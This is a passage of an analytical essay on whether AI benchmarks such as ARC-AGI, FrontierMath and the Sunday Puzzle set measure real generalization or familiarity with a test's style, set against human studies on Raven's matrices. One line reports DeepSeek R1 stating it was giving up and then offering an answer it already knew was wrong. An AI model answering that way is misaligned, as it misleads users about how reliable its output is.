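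ARC Prize chose a second hidden set instead. According to Chollet and colleagues, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks for the scores shown during the contest and 120 private tasks for the final result. The 2025 contest received 15,154 entries, and teams that tuned to the semi-private set would have gained little from its peculiarities in the final scoring. Small differences in the final scores can still be luck. The fourth- and fifth-place teams finished with 6.67% and 6.53%, a gap of less than one task.

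Chollet and colleagues wrote that this arrangement would eliminate the risk of overfitting to the private set. It does remove the advantage of knowing the particular tasks in the first hidden set. But what a team learned there about the author's habits remains useful on the second. If the author often writes puzzles that involve counting holes, the second set will probably include some too.

### FrontierMath: a developer with access to the problems

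Organisers can also deliberately give a developer the problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult maths problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and mostly kept unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

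Epoch then explained that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set that Epoch would use for independent checks. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch admitted it should have been more open with them.

A company that promises not to train on the problems can still use them in other ways. It could test 20 versions of a model on them and release the one that did best. This is tuning to the scores again, except that the company can run the test as often as it likes and study every mistake.

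The obvious check is to compare a model's results on problems its developer has with its results on problems the developer lacks. Epoch did this in January 2026 for GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems. The model solved five of these (18%) and ten of the 20 held-out problems (50%), so there was no sign that access had helped. However, the held-out problems may have been easier, and with so few problems the comparison could miss a modest advantage from access.

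By mid-2026, Anthropic led on Tier 4, although the arrangement Epoch had disclosed was with OpenAI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Early in the year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%. A company can evidently reach a high score without OpenAI's arrangement, but we can't tell from these scores whether access improved OpenAI's own results.

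### Hiding puzzles by date

A puzzle can also be hidden from a model because it didn't exist when the model was trained. The organisers then only need to know when the training data end and to stop the model from searching the web. They don't need to keep anything secret or trust anyone's servers.

The Sunday Puzzle on NPR, the American public radio network, is a good example because it has both new puzzles and a long public archive. Will Shortz, who also edits the *New York Times* crossword, has presented it since 1987. Each week he sets listeners a challenge, usually wordplay, and gives the answer a week later. An invented example is "Name a small animal in five letters. Change the first letter to get a building." The answer is "mouse", which becomes "house".

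A group of American researchers turned about 600 of these challenges into a benchmark, which they describe in *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (2025). They wanted problems that are hard to solve but need only general knowledge, with answers anyone can check. OpenAI's o1 scored highest in their first tests, at 59%. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote that it was giving up and then gave an answer it had already recognised as wrong.

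The puzzles and their answers are on the web, so a model could have memorised them. Arjun Guha, one of the researchers, said he had seen no evidence of this and pointed out that new puzzles come out every week. If a model can't search the web, it can't have seen puzzles that were broadcast after its training cutoff.

Such puzzles accumulate slowly, though. After 13 weeks there are only 13, and the standard error for a model that solves half of them is about 14 percentage points. A year's 52 puzzles reduce it to about 7, but by then the company will probably have released a newer model whose training data include many of them. Researchers who want to keep comparing new models on unseen puzzles have to keep replacing the test, and scores from different years may not be comparable if the difficulty changes.

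A new puzzle may also reuse an old idea. Shortz has broadcast roughly 2,000 weekly challenges, and many involve changing a letter, rearranging a word or joining two words. A model trained on the archive can try these operations first on next Sunday's puzzle. Listeners suggest many of the challenges, so the patterns are not all Shortz's own, but he selects the challenges and they have to suit the programme.

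### Hidden puzzles from the same pool

Drawing the public and hidden puzzles at random from one pool hides very little about the pool. Suppose an author uses some operation in 2% of all puzzles. About two of 100 hidden puzzles will require it, and the chance that 400 public puzzles contain no example of it is only about one in 3,000. An operation used in one puzzle out of 400 has a 37% chance of being absent from the public puzzles, but most sets of 100 hidden puzzles won't contain it either. The public puzzles are therefore most likely to reveal the operations that matter most for the hidden score. A date limit also hides very little if the author's habits stay the same from year to year.

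The 2020 ARC contest suggests that this happened with the first version. The winner solved only about a fifth of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues found that the teams together had solved 49% of them. All of these teams, including the winner, had used some form of brute-force search, so for nearly half the tasks, at least one team had chosen in advance a set of operations sufficient to solve them. Chollet and colleagues concluded that much of the set was not a useful signal of progress because such methods could solve it too easily.

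A private benchmark by a different author can have the same problem if its puzzles use common ideas. Guanghan Ning's Witness consists of unpublished interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in one game with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way, the model scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Overall, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

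Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from that genre of game, though the scores can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, and two games are too few to settle it. But a model that can state the rules before its first move didn't have to discover them by playing, even if nobody outside the test has seen the game. Secrecy would protect the rules as well as the puzzles only if the hidden puzzles came from a different pool.

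## Did hidden puzzles unlike the public ones solve the problem?

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, ARC Prize tried to draw the hidden puzzles from a separate pool from the public ones. By then it believed that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in the first two versions. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers who want to test generalization must deliberately make their hidden puzzles unlike anything they publish.

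### Games without instructions

The third version consists of 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help. A model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit an action. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

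ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the public game cd82, in which one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A player who notices these effects still has to work out that the goal is to recreate a target in the top-left corner.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize identifies each game by a four-character code instead of its name, because a name could hint at the goal.

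ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps two hidden sets of 55, a semi-private one for testing companies' models and a private one for its contest. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 outnumber the public ones by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The public games demonstrate the format and are not meant to teach everything the hidden ones require. According to the paper, the hidden games use a wider range of mechanics (the rules by which a game works), few of which appear in the public games. Someone who has mastered all 25 public games should therefore find mostly unfamiliar rules in the hidden ones.

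### How different are the hidden games?

ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. The studio considered two games probably too similar if a single program could win both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate winning programs combined.

Suppose the shortest winning program for each of two games has 400 lines, for a total of 800. The pair fails the test if a program of 400 lines or fewer can win both games. Any program that wins both also wins each one, so it must have at least 400 lines. The pair therefore fails only if one game's solution also works for the other unchanged. If the two solutions share 300 lines, a joint program needs those 300 plus 100 more for each game, or 500 in total. That is 37.5% shorter than the two separate programs combined, so the pair passes even though the games share three quarters of their logic.

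In practice the check may be stricter than this, because people rarely write the shortest possible program, and combining two programs can reveal more ways to shorten them. The paper calls it a practical test and does not report how many of the 9,045 possible pairs were compared. A hidden game could also share a different quarter of its logic with each of four public games and pass against all four. So the check rules out near-copies, but the claim that hidden and public mechanics overlap little depends mostly on the designers' judgment.

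### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent learning how the game works. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. ARC Prize divides this baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, which lowers its score little because finishing at that point would earn only 4%.

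Later levels carry more weight. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The table shows how these weights affect the score of an invented model that gets stuck on the fourth level, with a baseline of 10 actions on every level.

| Level | Weight | Model's actions | Level score | Points added to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
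| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4/15 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5/15 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The model finishes three of the five levels but scores only 11.25% for the game. A model that finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. A model can therefore score low even if it finishes most or all of the levels, so a score of 30% does not mean that it solved 30% of the games.

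ARC Prize changed the scoring after seeing how people and programs did on the public games. The baseline was originally the second-best person's performance, so one lucky early choice by that person could set a standard that others could hardly reach. Level scores also could not exceed 100%, so a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100% overall. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the new scoring uses the median person's performance as the baseline and raises the maximum for a level to 115%. Together, these changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

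In the same study, 458 members of the public were recorded playing the games for the first time, without being told that the test was related to AI. Each game that ARC Prize kept was completed by at least two people, which is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person does much worse. On the public games, 145 of 342 recorded attempts (42%) ended in a complete win. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. OpenAI later estimated from these records that the average tester would score 48%.

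### Did strategies carry over from one game to another?

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses (the software around a model) using only three of the public games. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search its own record of past moves. With this harness, models completed all three games in about as many actions as people. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

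ARC Prize concluded that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. These two results are weaker evidence for that than they look, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the team had worked with, yet the harness helped enormously with tr87 and not at all with bp35. bp35 may also simply be harder, since half of the people who tried tr87 completed it, compared with a seventh for bp35.

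The 2026 contest provides better evidence. In its account of the leading entries at the end of June, ARC Prize reports that Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who was in third place, said results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. Tufa Labs, in first place, found that the tools it had built by hand lowered the model's performance. Both observations fit a design in which the hidden games need different strategies from the public ones.

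A system can score extremely well on the public games without being able to solve hidden games that differ from them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, and it excludes public scores from its official leaderboard. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program's predictions and uses it to plan. Schema reached about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The method is general, but the team reran games with low scores using a stronger model and kept the better result. Without a run on the hidden games, nobody can tell how much of the 99% would carry over to them.

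### Mistaking new games for old ones

Early models often failed because they mistook the games for ones they already knew. ARC Prize examined 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. The models repeatedly interpreted what they saw as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong or another existing game, then wasted moves testing that game's rules. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout. It treated the paint game cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding an area with colour.

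Opus 4.7 sometimes won a level without understanding it. In ka59 it finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported the character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking targets and never recovered.

AI coding tools did the first pass of this analysis, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 gave its explanations in a special mode that required it to describe its thinking, so it may have thought somewhat differently in the scored runs. Still, the replays suggest that the designers avoided games the models knew. In these cases, the models' prior experience hurt them because it came from the wrong games. A model that had practised on games from the right family would make better first guesses, and a developer can see fairly clearly from the replays what it should practise.

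### From 0.5% to 100%

No model that ARC Prize tested at launch scored above 0.5%. sethkarten's *Continual Harness* gives the best verified score on 30 June as 1.5%. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on semi-private games under the harness that ARC Prize uses for every company. Where available, it also shows results under what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, a harness that uses the company's own features for managing a model's memory.

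| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

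The standard scores from October and November come from Faisal. ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it is so far above the standard score that it is presumably the adapter result. ARC Prize also lists 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol in September and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

Three companies scored 97% or more with the adapters within eight months of the launch, but the best model on the standard harness still scores just over 80%.

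### How much should a model remember?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled its developer, because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind those moves.

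The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens, but some games run to hundreds of moves. In a long game, the model would therefore lose the record of its early experiments, which reveal how the game works.

OpenAI switched on two features that it also uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

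The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is from the semi-private games. It is also unclear which set is easier. The April paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, and Sol's standard scores of 13.3% and 7.8% are consistent with that. However, ARC Prize's current testing policy lists the public games as harder.

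Chollet replied that a harness is not allowed if it was designed to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies with different settings may not compete on equal terms, but thought this was acceptable if everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost.

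ARC Prize therefore ran GPT-6 Astra both ways when the model came out on 2 September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
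| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter runs were also cheaper. The best one cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it did its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness carries forward. This would also help explain the 96.7% in the adapter, where a model set to no reasoning should have little private reasoning to retain.

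OpenAI has a good case that the standard harness partly measures how well a model retains its plans from one move to the next. The people who set the baseline could remember theirs, so a model that can't is at a disadvantage unrelated to novelty. ARC Prize also has a reason to keep the standard version, which gives every model the same interface and makes the model's notes visible, whereas outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

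However, memory can't explain the whole rise. TNW notes that the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, since both scores come from the standard harness. The gap is similarly large with OpenAI's harness. Astra scored 99.9%, while Sol scored roughly 30% according to a note on a published scorecard, quoted by the Hacker News commenter intenex. So Astra itself was much better at these games than Sol, which had come out less than two months earlier.

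### Better at adapting, or better prepared?

Astra may have improved because it adapts better to anything unfamiliar. Its notes offer some support for this. ARC Prize found that the model developed a compact notation during play for recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In the game s5i5, for example, it wrote a plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1. These notes concern the particular objects in that game, so the model must have worked out at least the details during play. But they don't show whether its training included similar mechanisms.

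Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It now reports that once models understand the rules, they tend to play about as efficiently as people.

A very good learner could be this efficient, but so could a player who has to explore less because the rules are familiar. ARC Prize could investigate this with data it already collects. For each level, it estimates the fewest actions that a player who fully understands the game would need. If that number is 12, the median person takes 30, and a model takes 13, the model has used only one action to explore. This would mean little on a late level, where the model could be using rules it had learned earlier. If it happened repeatedly on levels that introduce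 a new mechanic, it would suggest that the model already had a good idea of the rule.

Developers had the means to prepare a model. ARC Prize has published its toolkit, 25 complete games and a detailed account of how its studio designs them. Solutions are also checked automatically, because a level ends only when the player wins. A company could therefore have a model write new games, play them and learn from the successful attempts, much as it could with grid puzzles. ARC Prize promises to discount gains from such training as far as possible. It can refuse a harness made for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training data of a company's general-purpose model.

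OpenAI's disclosures do not settle the matter. Its *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could include practice on many kinds of games. According to a footnote, the harness changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that concerns the settings, not the training data.

Astra's results on other tests are mixed evidence. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad collection of benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, according to OpenAI's own table. A model that had become far better at handling anything new might have gained more. But Astra's score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, so its large gains were not confined to ARC Prize's games. It also improved at using computers, which, like the games, involves acting, watching the screen and correcting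 mistakes. Training for computer use could have helped with the games even if nobody was targeting them.

Comparing models from different companies raises the same difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. What Inkling had learned about grid puzzles hardly helped it in the games, so ARC-AGI-3 did test something different. Sonnet may adapt better over long sequences of actions, have better memory features, or have practised more on games.

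ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization and a step change in what models can do, but it does not claim that the model has human-level general intelligence. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. Faisal says the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will require new ideas, not just the use of known ones.

The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for AI, cautiously welcomed the system in "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", which members of a physics forum quote in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra seemed to build them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and regretted that so little was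 known about how the system worked. In 2024, he and Miles Brundage had bet on ten tasks for AI, including learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. That task is a wider test than ARC-AGI-3 because it isn't limited to one studio's games.

### The offline contest

The contest avoids some of these uncertainties because entries run offline on the private games and entrants have to publish their entries. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. A Tufa Labs entry had won with 12.58% in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, which had only three hidden games. That system used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and it explored widely to look for a winning sequence.

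By June 2026 Tufa Labs had changed its approach. Its entry then, The Duck, ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, and let it study each game by writing and running Python. The Duck kept discarding the oldest messages to save space. Tufa Labs attributed its progress to better base models and the use of images, and said it had kept the harness general.

The winning score shows that a system can do well on hidden games it had no chance of seeing, without the resources of a leading company. However, the contestants or the company that trained the base model could still have used similar games for practice.

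### What all the games have in common

ARC-AGI-3 no longer has a single author. More than a dozen developers designed its games, which should make any one person's habits less important. But they all worked for one studio, which finished the games before sorting them into one public set and two hidden sets, so the same people probably made games for all three.

The games also share an engine, a grid, a small set of actions and a list of design rules. A player who knows these rules can treat the first level as a lesson, expect later levels to build on it, and look for several mechanics instead of one. The player can also ignore any explanation that involves letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and can expect random key presses to usually fail, because the studio rejected levels that random play could win too often. The player must still discover how each hidden game works, but can do so with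 less exploration, and every action saved raises the score.

The design rules matter even more for look-alike games. If ARC Prize is right about how little the public and hidden games overlap, a developer that only varied the 25 public games would miss most of the hidden mechanics. But both sets follow the same published rules, so the developer could instead use those rules to generate games in the same format about objects, gravity, symmetry and characters with goals. Some of those games would probably use mechanics that are in the hidden set and absent from the public one.

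Researchers could test how much this matters by giving the same models games that come from another studio, use different conventions, and are about equally hard for people. Guanghan Ning's Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 made a smaller gain, is close to such a test.

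## Do people who know a test's style also score higher?

Outsiders can't control what a leading model practises before a test, but psychologists can control what people practise. Much of their work uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, the picture test that the RAVEN puzzles for neural networks imitate. John Raven designed it to measure how well people make sense of complex information. Scores agree closely with those on many other intelligence tests. Kunda (2016) explains in *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test* that this gave it a reputation as one of the best single-format measures of general intelligence. Like ARC-AGI, it is supposed to show how test-takers handle problems they haven't met before.

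### Five rules behind the pictures

*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) analysed Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, which has 12 introductory problems and 36 harder ones. Each problem is a three-by-three grid with eight answer options, a format that the RAVEN dataset copied. Five kinds of rule cover almost all the problems.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Invented example |
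|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same but differs between rows | Large shapes in one row, small ones in the next |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A size, number or position changes step by step | One dot, two dots, three dots |
| Figure addition or subtraction | Two pictures combine, or one removes part of another | A vertical and a horizontal line make a cross |
| Distribution of three values | The same three values appear in every row | A circle, a square and a star, in any order |
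| Distribution of two values | Two pictures share an element that the other lacks | A dot in the first and third pictures only |

In one of the easier problems, every picture shows a shape with lines through it. Each row has a diamond, a triangle and a square, and one of the three has dark lines, one striped and one clear. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and diagonal in the bottom row. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing picture must contain a square. By the same reasoning, its lines must be dark, and they must be diagonal like the others in that row. Only one option fits all three rules. Someone who noticed only the shapes might choose the wrong square.

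Raven's private notes show that he wrote problems around six characteristics, which roughly match these rules. His test therefore draws on a small set of rules, but it is still hard. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' experiments, 12 university students got 31% of 34 problems wrong. They made more mistakes on problems with more rules, and the number of rules accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates.

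Carpenter and colleagues argue that extra rules mainly make it harder to keep track of the solution. To test this, they taught 45 students a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks are moved between pegs, so the students only had to carry it out. Their errors still had a correlation of 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Keeping track of a plan may therefore matter a lot in Raven's test, although general ability could also explain why the same students did well on both.

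### Teaching people the rules

*The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning* (Lösche, 2016) reports four experiments in which some participants learned the rules just before the test. Lösche first published the experiments in 2015 with Jennifer Wiley and Marcus Hasselhorn. In the first experiment, the participants who learned the rules watched a video of under seven minutes that explained five of them ("always the same", "progress", "one of each", "plus" and "minus"), then had five minutes to practise on four problems. The control group watched a three-minute video that gave the standard instructions without explaining the rules, then had 12 minutes to practise on 12 problems.

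Everyone then took the same 26 of Raven's 36 harder problems, which Lösche had chosen because the five rules were enough to solve them.

| Experiment | Participants | Average score, untaught | Average score, taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 644 schoolchildren | 9.60 | 11.93 |
| 2 | 366 schoolchildren | 10.05 | 10.74 |
| 3 | 393 schoolchildren | 6.61 | 8.89 |
| 4 | 47 university students | 13.74 | 16.29 |

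The difference in the second experiment could be chance. The taught group happened to do worse on some of the memory tests, and the children sat close enough to see one another's screens. When Lösche compared children with similar memory scores, the taught ones solved about 1.5 more problems.

The gain of 2.3 problems in the first experiment is about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught child did better than about 70% of the untaught children. On the usual IQ scale, half a standard deviation is 7 or 8 points, a large effect for less than 12 minutes of preparation. The gain would probably be smaller on the full test, which includes problems that the five rules don't solve.

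In the third experiment, Lösche also asked the taught children to recall the five rules. They remembered 2.8 on average. Those who remembered none scored about the same as the control group, and those who remembered more tended to score higher. This is partly because children with better working memory, the ability to hold and use information in mind, remembered more rules and scored higher. But the relationship was still there, about half as strong, after Lösche accounted for working memory.

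Even so, the taught children solved fewer than half the problems in all three experiments. They still had to work out which rule applied to which part of each picture, and remember one result while looking for the next.

### Practice without a lesson

People can also improve by taking the test again. Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015), in *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, recorded the eye movements of 35 people who took Raven's advanced test in two sessions. Changes in strategy, seen in where people looked and in what order, explained a third of the variance in how much they improved. The remaining gains were not statistically significant. Hayes and colleagues conclude that higher scores after training may come from better strategy instead of greater intelligence. But a study of 35 people could easily miss a modest improvement in reasoning.

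In Lösche's fourth experiment, students who knew the rules spent 52% of their solving time on a problem before they first looked at the answer options, compared with 44% for the others. They also looked back and forth less often. This suggests that they more often used the strategy of working out the missing picture and then looking for it among the options, rather than studying the options and eliminating them one by one. ARC-AGI puzzles have no options, so their solvers have to construct the answer anyway.

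Unprepared people may also learn the rules during the test. Lösche describes a study in which Harrison, Shipstead and Engle put problems with the same rules next to each other. Working memory predicted success on the second problem better than on the first, perhaps because people with better working memory could reuse their first solution. But an earlier study found that working memory mattered most when a problem needed a new rule or combination of rules, so it isn't clear how much people learn this way.

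### Why did scores rise across generations?

IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade since the early twentieth century, according to The New Republic's *Our IQs Are Climbing, But We’re Not Getting Smarter*. At that rate, the average rises by one standard deviation in 50 years. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The gains were largest on Raven's and similar tests, which psychologists had considered nearly independent of culture because they require no vocabulary or school knowledge.

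In *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, Fox and Mitchum (2013) propose that modern life taught people to look for more abstract relations. A letter puzzle adapted from one of theirs shows the idea: ABC is to CAB as DAD is to BB_. The answer is A, because every letter then appears twice in each half. Moving the last letter to the front would explain the first half but not the second. Pairs are a familiar idea, but it is hard to stop thinking about particular letters and positions and try "pair" as the rule.

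To test their theory, Fox and Mitchum compared 2,256 young British adults tested around 1961 with 1,611 students from several countries born about 50 years later. They rated a rule as more abstract the more the matching parts of the pictures differed in appearance and position. The later group's gains were larger on problems with more abstract rules (a correlation of 0.60) but were only weakly related to the number of rules (−0.10).

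Fox and Mitchum showed that the kind of problem people found hard had changed. But the two groups solved similar shares of the problems, 60% and 63%, so the comparison didn't capture the large rise in scores they wanted to explain. The earlier group also did unusually well for its time, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

A second study compared people whose average age was 73 with people whose average age was 19. Some wrong options satisfy some of a problem's rules, so Fox and Mitchum could estimate how many rules people had found even when they answered wrong. Among people with the same total score, the older ones had found more rules. Fox and Mitchum think a larger share of the older people's lost points came from missing the most abstract rules. Ageing could also affect these results, but it can't explain the first study, where both groups were about 20 when they took the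 test.

Other researchers attribute the rising scores to better nutrition. In some countries, the gains were concentrated among people with low scores, as expected if better food helped the worst-nourished people most. Fox and Mitchum reply that food supplements have had only small effects on test scores, and that scores and nutrition often improved at different times and in different places. They also reject a genetic explanation, because a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers found the same rise within families. Better nutrition may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why people improved most on the more abstract problems.

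*Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) used data on 16,663 people and found that scores tended to rise less on tests that measure general ability better (a correlation of −0.38). If people had simply gained general ability, those tests should have shown the largest gains. Raven's is an exception, because it measures general ability well and still shows large gains. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) suggest that people have become better at tests whose problems follow rules. They compare this to the improvement from taking a test again, and note that Raven's is especially sensitive to both effects.

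Fox and Mitchum argue that people acquired a general habit of looking for abstract relations without learning it from Raven's problems. That habit is much broader than a lesson about five rules and could also help people with unfamiliar problems outside the test.

### Scores are comparable only after equal preparation

Suppose Mia would solve 12 of Lösche's 26 problems without a lesson and Leo would solve 11. If both take the lesson and each solve 2.3 more, Mia stays ahead, 14.3 to 13.3. If only Leo takes it, he scores higher, 13.3 to 12, but that doesn't show that he is better at discovering unfamiliar rules.

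Preparation therefore doesn't make a test useless if everyone gets the same amount. In Lösche's first and third experiments, scores correlated more strongly with working memory in the taught groups (0.62 and 0.61) than in the untaught groups (0.46 and 0.42). The test could still distinguish between people who knew the rules, but it may have depended less on their ability to discover rules and more on their ability to keep track of them. The evidence for this is mixed, since the second experiment showed no such change and a separate test of discovering rules predicted scores equally well in both groups.

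Subtracting 2.3 from Leo's score wouldn't solve the problem, because 2.3 is only an average. The lesson doesn't seem to have helped children who remembered none of the rules. An examiner would need to know whether Leo took the lesson and how much he learned from it.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

AI models have the same problem as Mia and Leo, except that outsiders usually don't know which models had the lesson. In 1990, Carpenter and colleagues described two computer programs that had Leo's advantage on Raven's test. One performed like the median student in their sample and the other like one of the best. The students had to find the rules themselves, but the programs, as Lösche points out, searched a list of rules that their makers had built in.

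AI systems can practise far more than people, however. Lösche's taught children practised on four problems, while NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, trained on 103,000 look-alike puzzles. At the usual 300 seconds each, a person would need about 8,600 hours to do them all, or more than four years of full-time work. The 3.2 million altered copies would take more than 130 years, so no experiment on people can show what that much practice would do.

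We also can't assume that knowing the rules helps a model and a person equally. Children forgot many of the rules within minutes and had to keep track of their results in their heads. A model that writes out its reasoning can record each result, so it may have less trouble applying rules it knows. But ARC-AGI has many more rules than Raven's test, and its author can combine them in more ways, so a short list of rules would help less.

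People can also find a problem harder when its symbols are unfamiliar. Fox and Mitchum describe a study by Meo, Roberts and Marucci that kept the relations in Raven's problems but replaced the figures with ordinary letters or invented letter-like symbols. People found the letters easiest, the invented symbols harder and Raven's own figures hardest. This is another reason to be cautious in interpreting GPT-5.2's lower ARC-AGI scores when punctuation replaced the digits.

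Comparisons between models and people on ARC-AGI-3 have a similar weakness. The human baseline comes from people playing each game for the first time, while the models may have practised on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize could add a second baseline by letting people practise on the 25 public games before they try the hidden ones. If they then needed far fewer moves, the games would have more in common than their makers intended, and models could benefit from practice too. Little or no improvement would be less informative, because a model can practise on far more than 25 games.

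## What can a high or low score still show?

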